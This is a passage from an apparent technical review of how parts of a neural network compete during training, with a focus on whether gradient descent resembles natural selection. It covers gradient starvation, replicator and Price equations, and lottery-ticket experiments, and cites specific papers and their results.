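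Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, intervened directly in the competition between two parallel pathways, A and B, each four layers deep. When they blocked learning in B for the first 150 epochs (passes through the data), A learned every feature, and B learned none even after they lifted the block. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a block from epoch 750 to epoch 900 made practically no difference. In the accompanying calculations, a short early block had a larger effect in deeper networks.

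A further experiment shows why B failed to catch up. The researchers blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from carrying one particular feature. B then learned only that feature. So the early block had not damaged B's ability to learn, but A had already accounted for everything else, which left no residual to train B on. This is the same kind of test as deleting the contrast unit, and it had a precedent in biology. If researchers cover one of a kitten's eyes early in life, the eye permanently loses vision, but it can still learn to use the part of the visual field where the other eye has been damaged.

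The experiment also shows that one parallel pathway need not come to dominate the other. By the time of the late block, the two pathways had learned every feature about equally.

An early win is also not always permanent. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Shi and colleagues had predicted that a tiny initial lead would let one pathway capture a whole feature. That prediction assumed infinitely small steps. Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and it cannot settle at a minimum where the sharpness (the curvature of the loss) exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, because each step overshoots.

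Kim and Lee proved that one pathway carrying a feature alone gives a sharper minimum than several pathways sharing it, if each pathway has more than two layers. For a feature of strength 1 and pathways of 20 layers, the sharpness is 20 with a single pathway and about 10.7 with two equal ones. With a step size between 0.1 and about 0.19, training can therefore settle at the shared solution but not at the single-pathway one. In their simulations, one pathway first took over, as the older theory predicted. Then the output began to oscillate, and the oscillations gradually moved part of the signal back to the other pathway. They saw the same reversal in a small nonlinear network.

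Which pathway carries a feature at the end of training can depend on the step size, which has nothing to do with how well either pathway carries it. This complicates any comparison with natural selection.

### Gradient starvation

The part of a network that fits the residual first may prevent the network from learning other useful things. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In its main example, one feature appears in every member of a class and another in only some. The network learns the common feature first, which slows its learning of the rarer one.

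Pezeshki and colleagues later formally defined the term in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if making the first stronger in the training data lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They studied the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classification, under which an example's push on the weights shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct label. If one feature raises the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.99, the example's push on every other feature falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

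In one thought experiment, a network learns from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. Once it has, almost no error remains from which it could learn chess.

One of their tests used coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, which is worse than guessing. The network had learned the colours, which left very little residual for learning the shapes.

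The researchers then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, called *spectral decoupling*. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already classifies correctly still contribute to the gradient. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73% of a network trained on the same images without colour. The network now learned the shapes in addition to the colours.

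The result was similar on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the group that the network classified worst rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell by about three points.

These results are good evidence that the exhausted residual was at least part of the problem, because a change designed to preserve the residual allowed neglected features to grow. They are weaker evidence of how well the remedy would work in practice, because the researchers tuned every method's settings with access to the test conditions in the digit task, and the photograph task required tuning four numbers.

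A network is sometimes better off not learning a starved feature. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant feature predicts new data as well as it predicts the training data, starvation can keep the network from fitting accidental details.

### When the starting weights are large

In the theory, competition between parts of a network is strongest when the weights start small. A very wide network whose weights start large already has a rich set of features in its random hidden units, so it can fit the data with tiny adjustments to many weights, and the hidden features barely change. Researchers call this the *lazy regime*, or the neural tangent kernel regime after the mathematical object that describes it.

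Since the parts hardly change in size, an early advantage can't compound. The network behaves more like the example with single weights, where the less useful part still contributed 0.2, than the example with small products, where it contributed 0.02.

Saxe and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights in their routing task, and every network fitted the training data. When the weights started small, the loss fell in stages, and the network formed a shared representation that worked on untrained routes. When they started large, the loss fell smoothly, each source of input kept its own random representation, and the network failed on untrained routes.

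The parts of a network still share a residual in the lazy regime. Pezeshki and colleagues proved their main theorem about starvation in this regime, for two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples. So competition can continue without size-dependent growth, though in a milder form.

How much competition one finds in this regime also depends on how one divides up the network. In the single-weight example, a and b compete for the same residual, but the same training can also be described without competition, as growth in the combination 2a + b while a − 2b stays constant. A lazy network trained on squared error can always be described in terms of independent directions. This is generally not possible with cross-entropy, because each example's contribution to the gradient depends on all its features together.

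Networks used in practice probably lie between these extremes. Berthier and colleagues note that the standard starting scale leads two-layer networks into the lazy regime as they become very wide, while some state-of-the-art systems use scalings related to the one that avoids it. How strongly the parts of a network compete therefore depends partly on the scaling engineers choose before training.

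## Does gradient descent contain the equations of natural selection?

A part of a network that is a product of two weights grows in proportion to its own size. The *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection, has the same property. In some simple networks, gradient descent changes each part's share of the total exactly as the equation describes for a type's share of a population. But training also alters the parts themselves while it enlarges or shrinks them, and the replicator equation leaves that out.

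### The replicator equation as a kind of climbing

Suppose a population contains several types. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, and let fᵢ be its fitness, meaning the rate at which it multiplies. The replicator equation, as Harper and Safyan (2020) give it in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

where f̄ is the average fitness of the population. If a type with fitness 2 makes up a tenth of a population and everything else has fitness 1, the average is 1.1, and the type's share starts rising at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, however fit it would have been.

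This doesn't look like gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed), because an ordinary gradient step has no factor of xᵢ. The factor comes from the way one measures distance. A gradient step gives the most improvement for a small distance moved, and on the usual measure a share that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 has moved as far as one that goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The *Fisher metric* instead divides each squared change by the share:

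distance² = sum of (change in xᵢ)² / xᵢ

On this measure, the first change is about seven times as large as the second.

Suppose each fᵢ is the slope of some quantity U, such as the average fitness, with respect to xᵢ. Let dᵢ be the change in xᵢ. The best small step maximizes the sum of fᵢdᵢ minus the sum of dᵢ²/(2εxᵢ), where ε sets the step size. The solution is dᵢ = εxᵢ(fᵢ − c) for some constant c. The shares always add up to 1, so the changes must add up to zero and c must equal f̄. This gives the replicator equation.

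Harper and Safyan point out that the match between gradient descent and the replicator equation holds only in special cases, because the fitnesses must all be slopes of the same quantity. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to the other, so their shares of the population cycle. In a network, every slope comes from a single loss. With squared error, any two parts also affect each other's gradient equally. Gradient descent with very small steps can therefore match the replicator equation only where some quantity always improves, so it can't reproduce the cycles.

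Computer scientists know the same equation in a version with separate steps, the *exponentiated update*:

new xᵢ = xᵢ × exp(η × fᵢ) / Z

Here η is the step size, and dividing by Z makes the new shares add up to 1. When η is small, the exponential is about 1 + ηfᵢ and Z is about 1 + ηf̄, so the share changes by about η × xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄). As the steps become infinitely small, the update becomes the replicator equation.

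### What happens when a weight is a square

Ordinary gradient descent updates weights by adding to them, but it can still change the strength of each part multiplicatively if that strength is the square of a weight.

Suppose a network has many fixed features, and the strength of feature i is aᵢ = rᵢ², where training adjusts rᵢ. Let gᵢ be the feature's usefulness, meaning how fast the loss would fall if aᵢ grew. A calculation like the earlier one for a product of two equal weights gives

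daᵢ/dt = 4 × aᵢ × gᵢ

Let pᵢ be the feature's share of the total strength, and let ḡ be the average usefulness, weighted by these shares. Then

dpᵢ/dt = 4 × pᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ)

This is the replicator equation with usefulness as fitness, but four times as fast. If each strength is the product of two equal weights, it is twice as fast.

In the earlier example with the output 2a + b, a is the more useful part. Its share of the total a + b rises from 0.5 to about 0.96 when both parts start at 0.001, but only to 0.67 when both start at 0.1. The shares stop changing once the residual reaches zero, so this kind of selection can end long before the fitter part makes up nearly all of the total.

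Real training takes finite steps, so the match is approximate. Chizat and Bach (2020) show in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that one step multiplies aᵢ by (1 + 2ηgᵢ)², whereas the exponentiated update would multiply it by exp(4ηgᵢ). If ηgᵢ is 0.05, these factors are 1.210 and 1.221. The match was close enough for them to use known results about exponentiated updates to prove how quickly such a network approaches its final solution.

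They also compared networks of 1,000 hidden units in which they trained either both layers or only the output weights. Training only the output weights is additive, because each unit's contribution then contains just one trainable weight. Training both layers produced a boundary between the two classes made of straight pieces, which reflects a preference for solutions that use few neurons, while training only the output weights produced a smooth boundary. On problems with more inputs, training both layers also gave fewer errors on new data. These results fit the idea that multiplicative growth concentrates strength in a few parts, but they don't show that it caused the differences, because training both layers also lets the neurons change what they respond to.

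### Additive, exponential and faster growth

The earlier examples with products of two and three weights are cases of a general rule. If a part's strength a is the product of L equal weights and its usefulness is g, gradient descent gives

da/dt = L × a^(2 − 2/L) × g

When L is 1, growth doesn't depend on size. A rare part gains as much as an equally useful common one, so its share catches up.

When L is 2, growth is exponential, and a new circuit that is even slightly more useful than a large established one grows faster in proportion to its size. "Survival of the fittest" fairly describes this case, at least while some residual remains to fit.

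When L is 3 or more, growth is faster than exponential, and being common is an advantage in itself. If the incumbent is 1,000 times larger than a newcomer, the newcomer has to be more than 10 times as useful to grow at a higher percentage rate when each is made of three weights, and more than about 32 times as useful when each is made of four.

One could still make the three-weight case fit the replicator equation by calling 3 × a^(1/3) × g the part's "fitness", because any set of positive quantities obeys the equation if fitness just means percentage growth rate. The match in the two-weight case is more informative because one can calculate usefulness from the part's output and the current residual, without measuring how fast the part grows.

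### Neurons that turn as they grow

So far the features have been fixed, but training a real network also changes what each neuron responds to. *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent* (Chizat, 2020) gives the strongest formal result about both changes together.

The result covers networks with one hidden layer in which doubling all of a neuron's weights, incoming and outgoing, quadruples its output. ReLU neurons like those in the six-weight network have this property. As in Alternating Gradient Flows, one can describe a neuron by its size and direction. Since the neuron's output grows with the square of its size, Chizat treats the squared size as an amount of mass at that direction.

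Let ν(θ) be the mass at direction θ. Let u(θ) be the usefulness of that direction, meaning how fast the loss would fall if one added a little mass there. For gradient descent with very small steps,

∂ν/∂t = 4νu − div(ν∇u)

The first term is *growth*, or reaction, which multiplies the mass at each direction according to its usefulness. The second is *transport*, which turns each neuron toward directions where usefulness is higher. Here ∇u is the slope of usefulness, and "div" is the net flow of mass out of a direction.

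Transport moves mass without changing the total, so dividing by the total mass changes only the growth term. If p is the share of mass at each direction and ū is the average usefulness, the growth term becomes 4p(u − ū). This is the replicator equation again, with a continuous range of types.

Weight decay subtracts the same amount from the usefulness of every direction, like a death rate that is equal for all types, so it drops out of the equation for shares. But it affects which directions keep any mass. Chizat shows that at the best solution, a direction's usefulness exactly offsets the decay wherever there is mass and does not exceed it anywhere else. This resembles what biologists call an evolutionarily stable state, a mixture of types that no rare newcomer can invade.

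The outcome also depends on variation among the neurons at the start. Chizat and Bach prove that a very wide network of this kind finds the best solution for classification, but the proof assumes that the neurons initially cover every direction and that training converges. If all the neurons start in the same direction, they keep sharing one direction and usually miss the best solution.

The same paper gives a formula for how fast the network's performance improves, leaving aside changes in the network's overall size. The rate is the average squared slope of usefulness plus four times the variance of usefulness. The variance term closely parallels a result by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher, who tied the speed of natural selection to the variance in fitness. If all neurons are equally useful, growth can't change their shares, but transport can still improve every one of them.

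Here too, a small neuron changes direction long before it becomes influential. Take a neuron with one input weight, starting at 0.001, and one output weight, starting at 0. Suppose the residual pushes each weight up at a rate equal to the other weight. After one unit of time, the neuron's direction is 96% as useful as the best possible direction, but its size has only about doubled, to 0.0019. If the residual stayed the same, the neuron would reach a size of 1 at about time 7.25.

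In biological terms, training adjusts variants before it amplifies them. This reading is an inference from the equations, and neither Chizat nor Kunin and colleagues describe it this way. A neuron keeps the changes that transport makes to it, so the process is closer to Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during their lives than to natural selection.

Selection can still act despite retuning, because neurons can settle in different directions, each more useful than any direction close to it. If one neuron's direction is 10% less useful than another's, its mass grows about 250,000-fold in the time the better neuron's mass grows a millionfold.

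### Adding real births and deaths

Gradient descent can be correctly described with or without a growth term, depending on whether a neuron's size is treated as the amount of its type or as one of its traits. *Global convergence of neuron birth-death dynamics* (Rotskoff, Jelassi and colleagues, 2019) describes ordinary gradient descent as transport only. Each neuron is a point moving through the space of all its weights, so a neuron that gets larger has moved to another point in that space. Chizat's version has a growth term because it treats size as the amount of a type.

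Rotskoff and colleagues then add copying. After each gradient step, their algorithm compares every neuron's effect on the loss with the average. It randomly deletes worse-than-average neurons and duplicates better ones, with a probability that rises with the difference from the average. It then deletes or duplicates a few more at random to keep the total number fixed. This adds little computation, because gradient descent already computes most of the quantities used in the comparison.

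With gradient descent alone, all the neurons can come to rest at points where the slope is zero, even though better positions exist elsewhere. Rotskoff and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very many neurons, training with births and deaths can settle only at the lowest possible loss, provided every possible neuron is present at the start. Births and deaths also make the loss fall faster, by an amount proportional to the variance in the neurons' effects. Training sped up in their tests on simple problems. They advise against using births and deaths without gradient descent, because copying can only adjust the amounts of neurons that already exist.

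This algorithm has the reproduction and inheritance that ordinary training lacks. Yet in the networks Chizat studied, copying a neuron has the same effect as enlarging it. A neuron of size 2 produces the same output as four neurons of size 1 that point in the same direction. Chizat also shows that training depends only on how much mass each direction holds, not on how many neurons share it. So the four copies would turn and grow together, and would match the single large neuron for the rest of training.

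Fernando and colleagues refused to count a strengthened synapse as two synapses because real copies can separate and then vary independently. This reason for insisting on copies is weaker for neurons trained by gradient descent, since identical neurons in a network receive identical gradients and don't separate. Copying would add independent variation only if another process, such as separate random noise for each copy, made the copies drift apart. The algorithm of Rotskoff and colleagues instead gains its advantage by replacing neurons in poor positions with copies of neurons in good ones. They also suggest a variant that sometimes adds new random neurons, which would bring in new variation.

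### Dividing change with the Price equation

George Price's equation offers a way to separate selection among neurons from changes within them. It compares a population before and after some change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, and an individual's fitness w is its share of the population afterwards divided by its share before. The first term, the covariance of fitness with the trait, is *selection*, which is large when individuals with more of the trait gain share. The second term is *transmission*, the average change in the trait between parents and offspring, weighted by fitness. For neurons, transmission corresponds to retuning.

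The first training step of the six-weight network gives an example. The trait here is each unit's weight from the right pixel, which starts at −1 in the contrast unit and 0 in the brightness unit. The step leaves the contrast unit's weight unchanged and moves the brightness unit's to −0.009. It also raises the contrast unit's output weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and the brightness unit's from 0.30 to 0.31.

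If we define a unit's share as its fraction of the total output weight, the average trait falls from −0.5 to about −0.5274. Selection accounts for 0.0231 of this fall, or about 84%, and retuning accounts for the other 0.0043.

But nothing requires one to measure shares by output weight. Gardner allows any weighting in which the shares add up to 1, and gives the example of counting physically larger individuals for more. The same training step then divides in quite different ways:

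| How one measures a unit's share | Change from selection | Change from retuning | Selection as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight | −0.0231 | −0.0043 | 84% |
| Squared size of all its weights | −0.0028 | −0.0031 | 48% |
| Each unit counts once | 0 | −0.0045 | 0% |

A biologist would normally count as in the last row, which gives no selection because no unit was born or died. The equation is correct in every row, so it can't be used to choose among them.

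The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any change, and fitting it to a network can't be evidence that the network resembles an evolving population. This objection is a more precise form of Crick's complaint that almost every theory of learning would count as selection. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no predictions, and reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know just that. Similarly, the equation defines selection, and anyone who uses it must name the unit, the population, the trait and the measure of fitness.

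That is a good defence of the equation, but it depends on justifying the choice of measure. For the networks in Chizat's result, there is a reason to prefer squared size, since it determines both how much a direction contributes to the output and how the direction will develop. The six-weight network also has a measure that determines both. Nobody has yet shown that such a measure exists for a circuit spread over many layers.

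### Optimisers derived from evolution

Several recent papers start from evolutionary equations and arrive at the methods that engineers use to train networks. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, derives the formula

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

For a population, θ is the average value of each trait, and f is the slope of fitness with respect to each trait. M is the covariance matrix of the traits, which gives how much each one varies and how they vary together. The bias b covers changes that don't come from selection, and ξ is random noise. Natural selection, gradient descent and Newton's method (which adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss) all have this form, with different choices for the terms.

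To get from a population to one network, Frank lets the population shrink around its average. The covariance then goes to zero, and another measure of distance replaces it as M. In ordinary gradient descent, that measure is the learning rate. The algebra is sound, but this step removes the variation that a population needs to respond to selection. A single network can learn without it, at whatever rate an engineer chooses. Frank also says that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis.

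In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative", because it labels the parts of an optimiser without specifying what kind of evolution would produce it. Grimmer instead starts from an asexual population whose genotypes are lists of continuous numbers, and proves that stochastic gradient descent and many versions of Newton's method correctly simulate this population if one adds a particular amount of random noise. The noise represents genetic drift, and its size depends on the mutation rate and on how the variation in the population is changing. Adam, a widely used optimiser, correctly simulates the population only after a change to its momentum, the part of each step carried over from earlier steps.

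Vanchurin's *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) gives a third derivation. It starts from the Price equation, derives the Lande equation, a standard equation for how average traits evolve, and interprets the result as gradient ascent in which the covariance of the traits sets the measure of distance. The derivation assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness is roughly linear near the population's average.

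Harper and Safyan make use of the shared mathematics by adding momentum to the replicator equation. They show that, in continuous time, carrying over 90% of the previous step makes the population follow the same path ten times as fast. But in all three derivations, an individual is a whole organism or a complete list of weights. The derivations compare training one network with evolving a population of networks, so they can't show whether the neurons or circuits inside one network form a population.

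### From two layers to a transformer

Chizat's result does concern the parts of one network. It identifies the quantity that acts as fitness and predicts how fast each part will grow. The equation holds for any number of neurons, as long as they scale in the right way and respond smoothly to changes in their weights. The guarantees about where training ends are much weaker. Chizat says that the bounds on convergence are not useful for neural networks, and the number of neurons they require grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The theorem of Chizat and Bach concerns infinitely wide networks, gives no rate of convergence and only partly covers ReLU neurons, whose response has a kink.

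The competition it describes may also take time to appear. Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network with very large weights and trained it with small steps. At first the network was in the lazy regime, with its features almost fixed. Later it left that regime and approached the solution predicted by their theory of growth and transport.

Nobody has established a similar result for deep transformers. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds its contribution directly to the output, so its direction and the residual determine its usefulness. In a deep network, a neuron's input depends on earlier layers and its effect on the output depends on later ones, and training changes all of them at the same time. Many transformers also rescale their activations between layers, so a neuron with larger weights doesn't necessarily have more influence.

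The optimiser may matter as much as the depth. When a strength is the square of a weight r, the gradient is proportional to r, so small parts grow slowly under ordinary gradient descent. Adam largely cancels that factor by dividing each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A small weight then moves about as far in each step as a large one, and growth is closer to additive than to exponential. Where this happens, the replicator equation no longer describes training, even in a two-layer network.

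## What do lottery-ticket experiments show about candidates present at the start?

Selection needs candidates, and the obvious place to look for them in a network is the random starting weights. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on *winning tickets*, sparse subnetworks that match the full network's performance when trained alone from their original starting weights.

### Train, prune, reset and repeat

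Engineers have long known that they can remove most of a trained network's weights, often 90%, and restore its accuracy with a little more training. But if they gave the remaining connections new random weights and trained this sparse network from the beginning, it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried giving the remaining connections their original starting weights instead. Their procedure was:

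1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, for example the smallest 20% in each layer.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in the saved copy.
5. Train again with the removed weights fixed at zero, and repeat.

The first network tested had 266,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits. Seven rounds of pruning left about 21% of the weights. Trained alone, this subnetwork reached its lowest error on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network did. With 13.5% of the weights left, the subnetwork was also about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network. Performance fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained, after about 15 rounds.

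As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random weights. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The pattern of connections therefore couldn't explain the whole result.

The original weights seem to matter mainly through their signs. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that pruned networks still trained well with new starting weights if every weight kept its original sign. This worked even when all the remaining weights in a layer started at the same size.

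### Rewinding to an early step

The procedure worked less well on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested it on ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising photographs. The subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. The starting weights that pruning selected gave almost no advantage, since the same connections with new random weights reached 73.4% and randomly chosen connections reached 73.1%.

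The remedy was *rewinding*, which means resetting the remaining weights to their values a short way into training rather than at the start. To see why this helped, the researchers tested how much the outcome of training depended on chance. They took a network at some step of training, made two copies, and finished training each with the examples in a different random order. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions:

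mixed weights = (1 − α) × W₁ + α × W₂

They measured the error for 30 values of α between 0 and 1, and called the network *stable* if the error never rose more than two percentage points above the average error of the two trained copies. The copies of a stable network have reached the same region of low error, and the error stays low along the straight path between them, a property called *linear mode connectivity*.

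Only the small digit network was stable from the start. In the larger networks, some mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing. ResNet-50 became stable after 20% of training, and its pruned subnetwork after 5.5%. The subnetwork could match the full network's accuracy when rewound to about that point, but not when reset to the start. Randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size in the larger networks never became stable or matched the full network's accuracy.

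Frankle and colleagues stopped calling the rewound subnetworks "winning tickets" because the subnetworks' weights were no longer random. For ResNet-50, the first 5.5% of training is about five passes through more than a million photographs. That training may have selected among candidates that existed at the start, or it may have created the candidates. The rewinding experiments don't distinguish between these.

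Rewinding was still the standard of comparison at the end of 2025. Arora and Teuscher (2025) reported in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* that they knew of no other pruning method with a better trade-off between size and accuracy than rewinding. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes the stability test as useful for analysing tickets.

Several methods that need less computation try to choose the connections before any training. According to Arora and Teuscher, shuffling the choice of connections within each layer does not hurt these methods' performance. The methods therefore seem to find how many connections each layer needs, but not which ones. When the researchers kept only 1.44% of the weights in ResNet-20, a smaller network, three of these methods reached 63% to 70% accuracy. Rewinding reached 80.9% but took 3,058 passes through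 the data.

Their own method reached 80.3% with 320 passes. It freezes the network after seven and a half passes, then searches for a set of connections that preserves the full network's outputs. It can therefore find a good subnetwork without finishing a training run, but it still needs a partly trained network and a search guided by data. At this size, none of the subnetworks came close to the 91.7% that Frankle and colleagues measured for the full ResNet-20.

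### Three claims under one name

People use the phrase "lottery ticket hypothesis" for at least three claims:

- **Trainability:** the network contains a sparse subnetwork that could learn the task alone.
- **Ready-made performance:** the network contains a subnetwork that already performs the task, before any training, once one removes everything else.
- **Amplification:** ordinary training works by finding such a subnetwork and strengthening it.

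Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy, and their experiments support this for small networks. They also conjectured that gradient descent amplifies such a subnetwork while training the full network, but they said they had not shown this. The conjecture is the claim that matters for selection, and it does not follow from the hypothesis.

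A variation on the six-weight network has two identical contrast units, each with an output weight starting at 0.3, and training adjusts only those two weights. Both receive the same gradient, so both settle at 0.5. If one unit is then deleted and the other is reset to 0.3 and trained alone, its weight rises to 1 and it solves the task, so it is a winning ticket. But the deleted unit would have done just as well, and the original training did not favour either one.

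Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights. This rules out that those weights were already close to their trained values at the start. It is only weak evidence for amplification, because the procedure keeps whichever weights end up large, and weights that grew a lot are more likely to be among them.

### Subnetworks that work without training

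An untrained network can contain subnetworks that already perform well above chance. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, noted which weights ended up large, and went back to the untrained version, which was about 10% accurate, no better than guessing. Keeping only those weights, at their random starting values, raised accuracy to nearly 40%. Keeping only the large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to 80%. A choice of which weights to keep is a *mask*, and they named masks that work without training *supermasks*.

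"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" explains the result with the phrase "masking is training". The weights that pruning removes are often ones that training was already moving toward zero, so setting them to zero completes that movement. One experiment tested this by holding the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero, and performance fell except when pruning was very heavy. Another experiment set to zero only the pruned weights that had moved toward zero during training. This worked as well as ordinary pruning at low levels of pruning and better at high levels.

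A pruning mask can carry a lot of information from the training run. Specifying which 21% of 266,000 weights to keep takes about 197,000 bits. A pruned network's success therefore doesn't show that the right subnetwork was already distinguished from the others at the start, because pruning may have selected it.

Researchers can also train the mask directly and never change the weights. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method that gives each weight a score s, keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) used another method and found, in a large random network, an untrained subnetwork that classified photographs as accurately as a trained ResNet-34.

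In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used the same random weight matrix in every layer of a translation network, so the layers differed only in which weights their masks kept. With word representations from a trained model, the network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation test and 92% of a larger one's on another.

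Mathematical proofs also show that a sufficiently wide random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network. For example, the subnetwork can imitate a connection with weight 0.37 by keeping a subset of the random connections that do the same job, chosen so that their weights add up to about 0.37. Twenty such connections have more than a million subsets, so one subset will usually come very close. Each extra connection doubles the number of subsets, so the random network does not have to be enormously larger than the one it imitates.

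A subnetwork that works without training once other connections are pruned may do nothing in the full network, so its performance doesn't imply that gradient descent would amplify it. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 from the left pixel and a weight of −2 from an input that is always 1. It computes max(0, left − 2), which is 0 for every picture. If the second connection is removed, the unit detects a bright left pixel. In the full network, though, the unit is never active, so the slope of the loss is zero for all its weights and gradient descent would never amplify it.

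### Finding the way back to one solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that winning tickets mostly return to the solution from which they came. If a ticket were simply a good starting point, one might expect it to learn different solutions in different training runs. The researchers compared the pruned network with its trained weights, the ticket, and a control with the same connections but new random weights.

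In a ResNet-50 with 80% of the weights removed, the ticket started from its weights at about the sixth pass through the data. After training, its weights were more than five times closer to those of the pruned solution than the control's were. A straight path from the ticket to the pruned solution crossed no barrier of higher loss, while the path from the control did.

The ticket's answers were also similar to those of the pruned solution. The two disagreed on 9.4% of the test photographs, compared with 16.2% for networks pruned from separate training runs and 20.3% for the control. On handwritten digits, repeated runs from a ticket disagreed with one another on 0.4% of images, while repeated runs from a single random start disagreed on 3.2%, so sharing a starting point was not enough to produce the similarity.

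Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution. This weakens the case that pruning uncovers generally promising candidates, but it doesn't refute amplification. If ordinary training had strengthened one subnetwork and not the rest, that subnetwork might well find the same solution again when trained alone. But the mask comes from the finished run, so its success can't be independent evidence of what happened during that run.

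Observing the parts of an oversized network as it learns would provide more direct evidence. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault (2026) studied restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of network, trained on data generated by another such machine. When the trained network was larger than necessary, only some of its hidden units came to resemble those of the network that generated the data. Thériault proposes this as a toy model of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The result is consistent with amplification, but it doesn't establish that the successful units had an advantage at the start.

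### Can a network contain every useful detector?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that networks are too small for training to work by picking out ready-made detectors. For a picture of ten pixels, each dark or bright, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no functions, or about 10³⁰⁸, and a network with a trillion neurons could contain only a tiny fraction of them. He accepted that some neurons might detect edges from the start, because edge detectors are simple, but thought it implausible that any would already recognise dogs.

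One objection was that this counts neurons when it should count subnetworks, which are far more numerous. The proofs about wide random networks support the objection. Wentworth replied that such a subnetwork recognises dogs only when disconnected from the rest of the network. While it is connected, its neurons don't respond to dogs in particular, so gradient descent has no signal to strengthen them. The silent unit is an extreme case.

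One participant in the discussion imagined a network in which every pair of units has many parallel connections, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, both positive and negative. A mask that kept the right connections could turn this network into practically any circuit with the same number of units, yet it seems wrong to say that the original network contains anything useful. Another participant compared the idea to a sculptor's remark that the statue was already inside the stone.

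A better objection was that the detector need not be a single neuron. If some weighted combination of neurons responds to dogs, gradient descent can easily find it. Wentworth agreed that something broader than single neurons would be reasonable, and his own proposal was broader still. He suggested that the candidates are the functions a network can reach through small changes to its weights:

new output ≈ starting output + sum of (change in each weight × slope of the output for that weight)

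The slopes depend on the input, so each weight contributes its own function. In the six-weight network, the slope of the output with respect to the weight from the right pixel into the brightness unit is 0.3 when both pixels are bright and 0 for the other three pictures. The network therefore has a detector for "both pixels bright" among its candidates, although neither of its units detects this. The network's *tangent space* is the set of all functions that can be built in this way. On Wentworth's account, many functions in it fit the training data, and training picks one of them more or less at random.

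The proposal concerns which functions training can eventually reach over many steps, so unbalanced data may not rule it out, as someone worried it would. If a hundred examples push the weights one way and a single example pushes them another, the first gradient step will mostly reflect the hundred. But as the error on the common examples shrinks, the rare one has more influence on the gradient.

A more serious problem is that if the approximation holds, as in the lazy regime, each neuron computes roughly the same function throughout training, so the proposal can't explain how networks learn new features. Fitting the data within the tangent space alone is one way to test the proposal. Commenters reported that such models usually do somewhat worse than the original networks, mostly on problems that are not especially hard. Wentworth's proposal gives a precise list of starting candidates, but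 it applies best when the parts of a network change least, which is also when they compete least.

### Codes that compete for room

Researchers can more easily see what a ticket preserves when they can read a network's internal features directly. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) built such a network to report whether at least one of several logical clauses is true. A clause is true when all four of its input variables are on.

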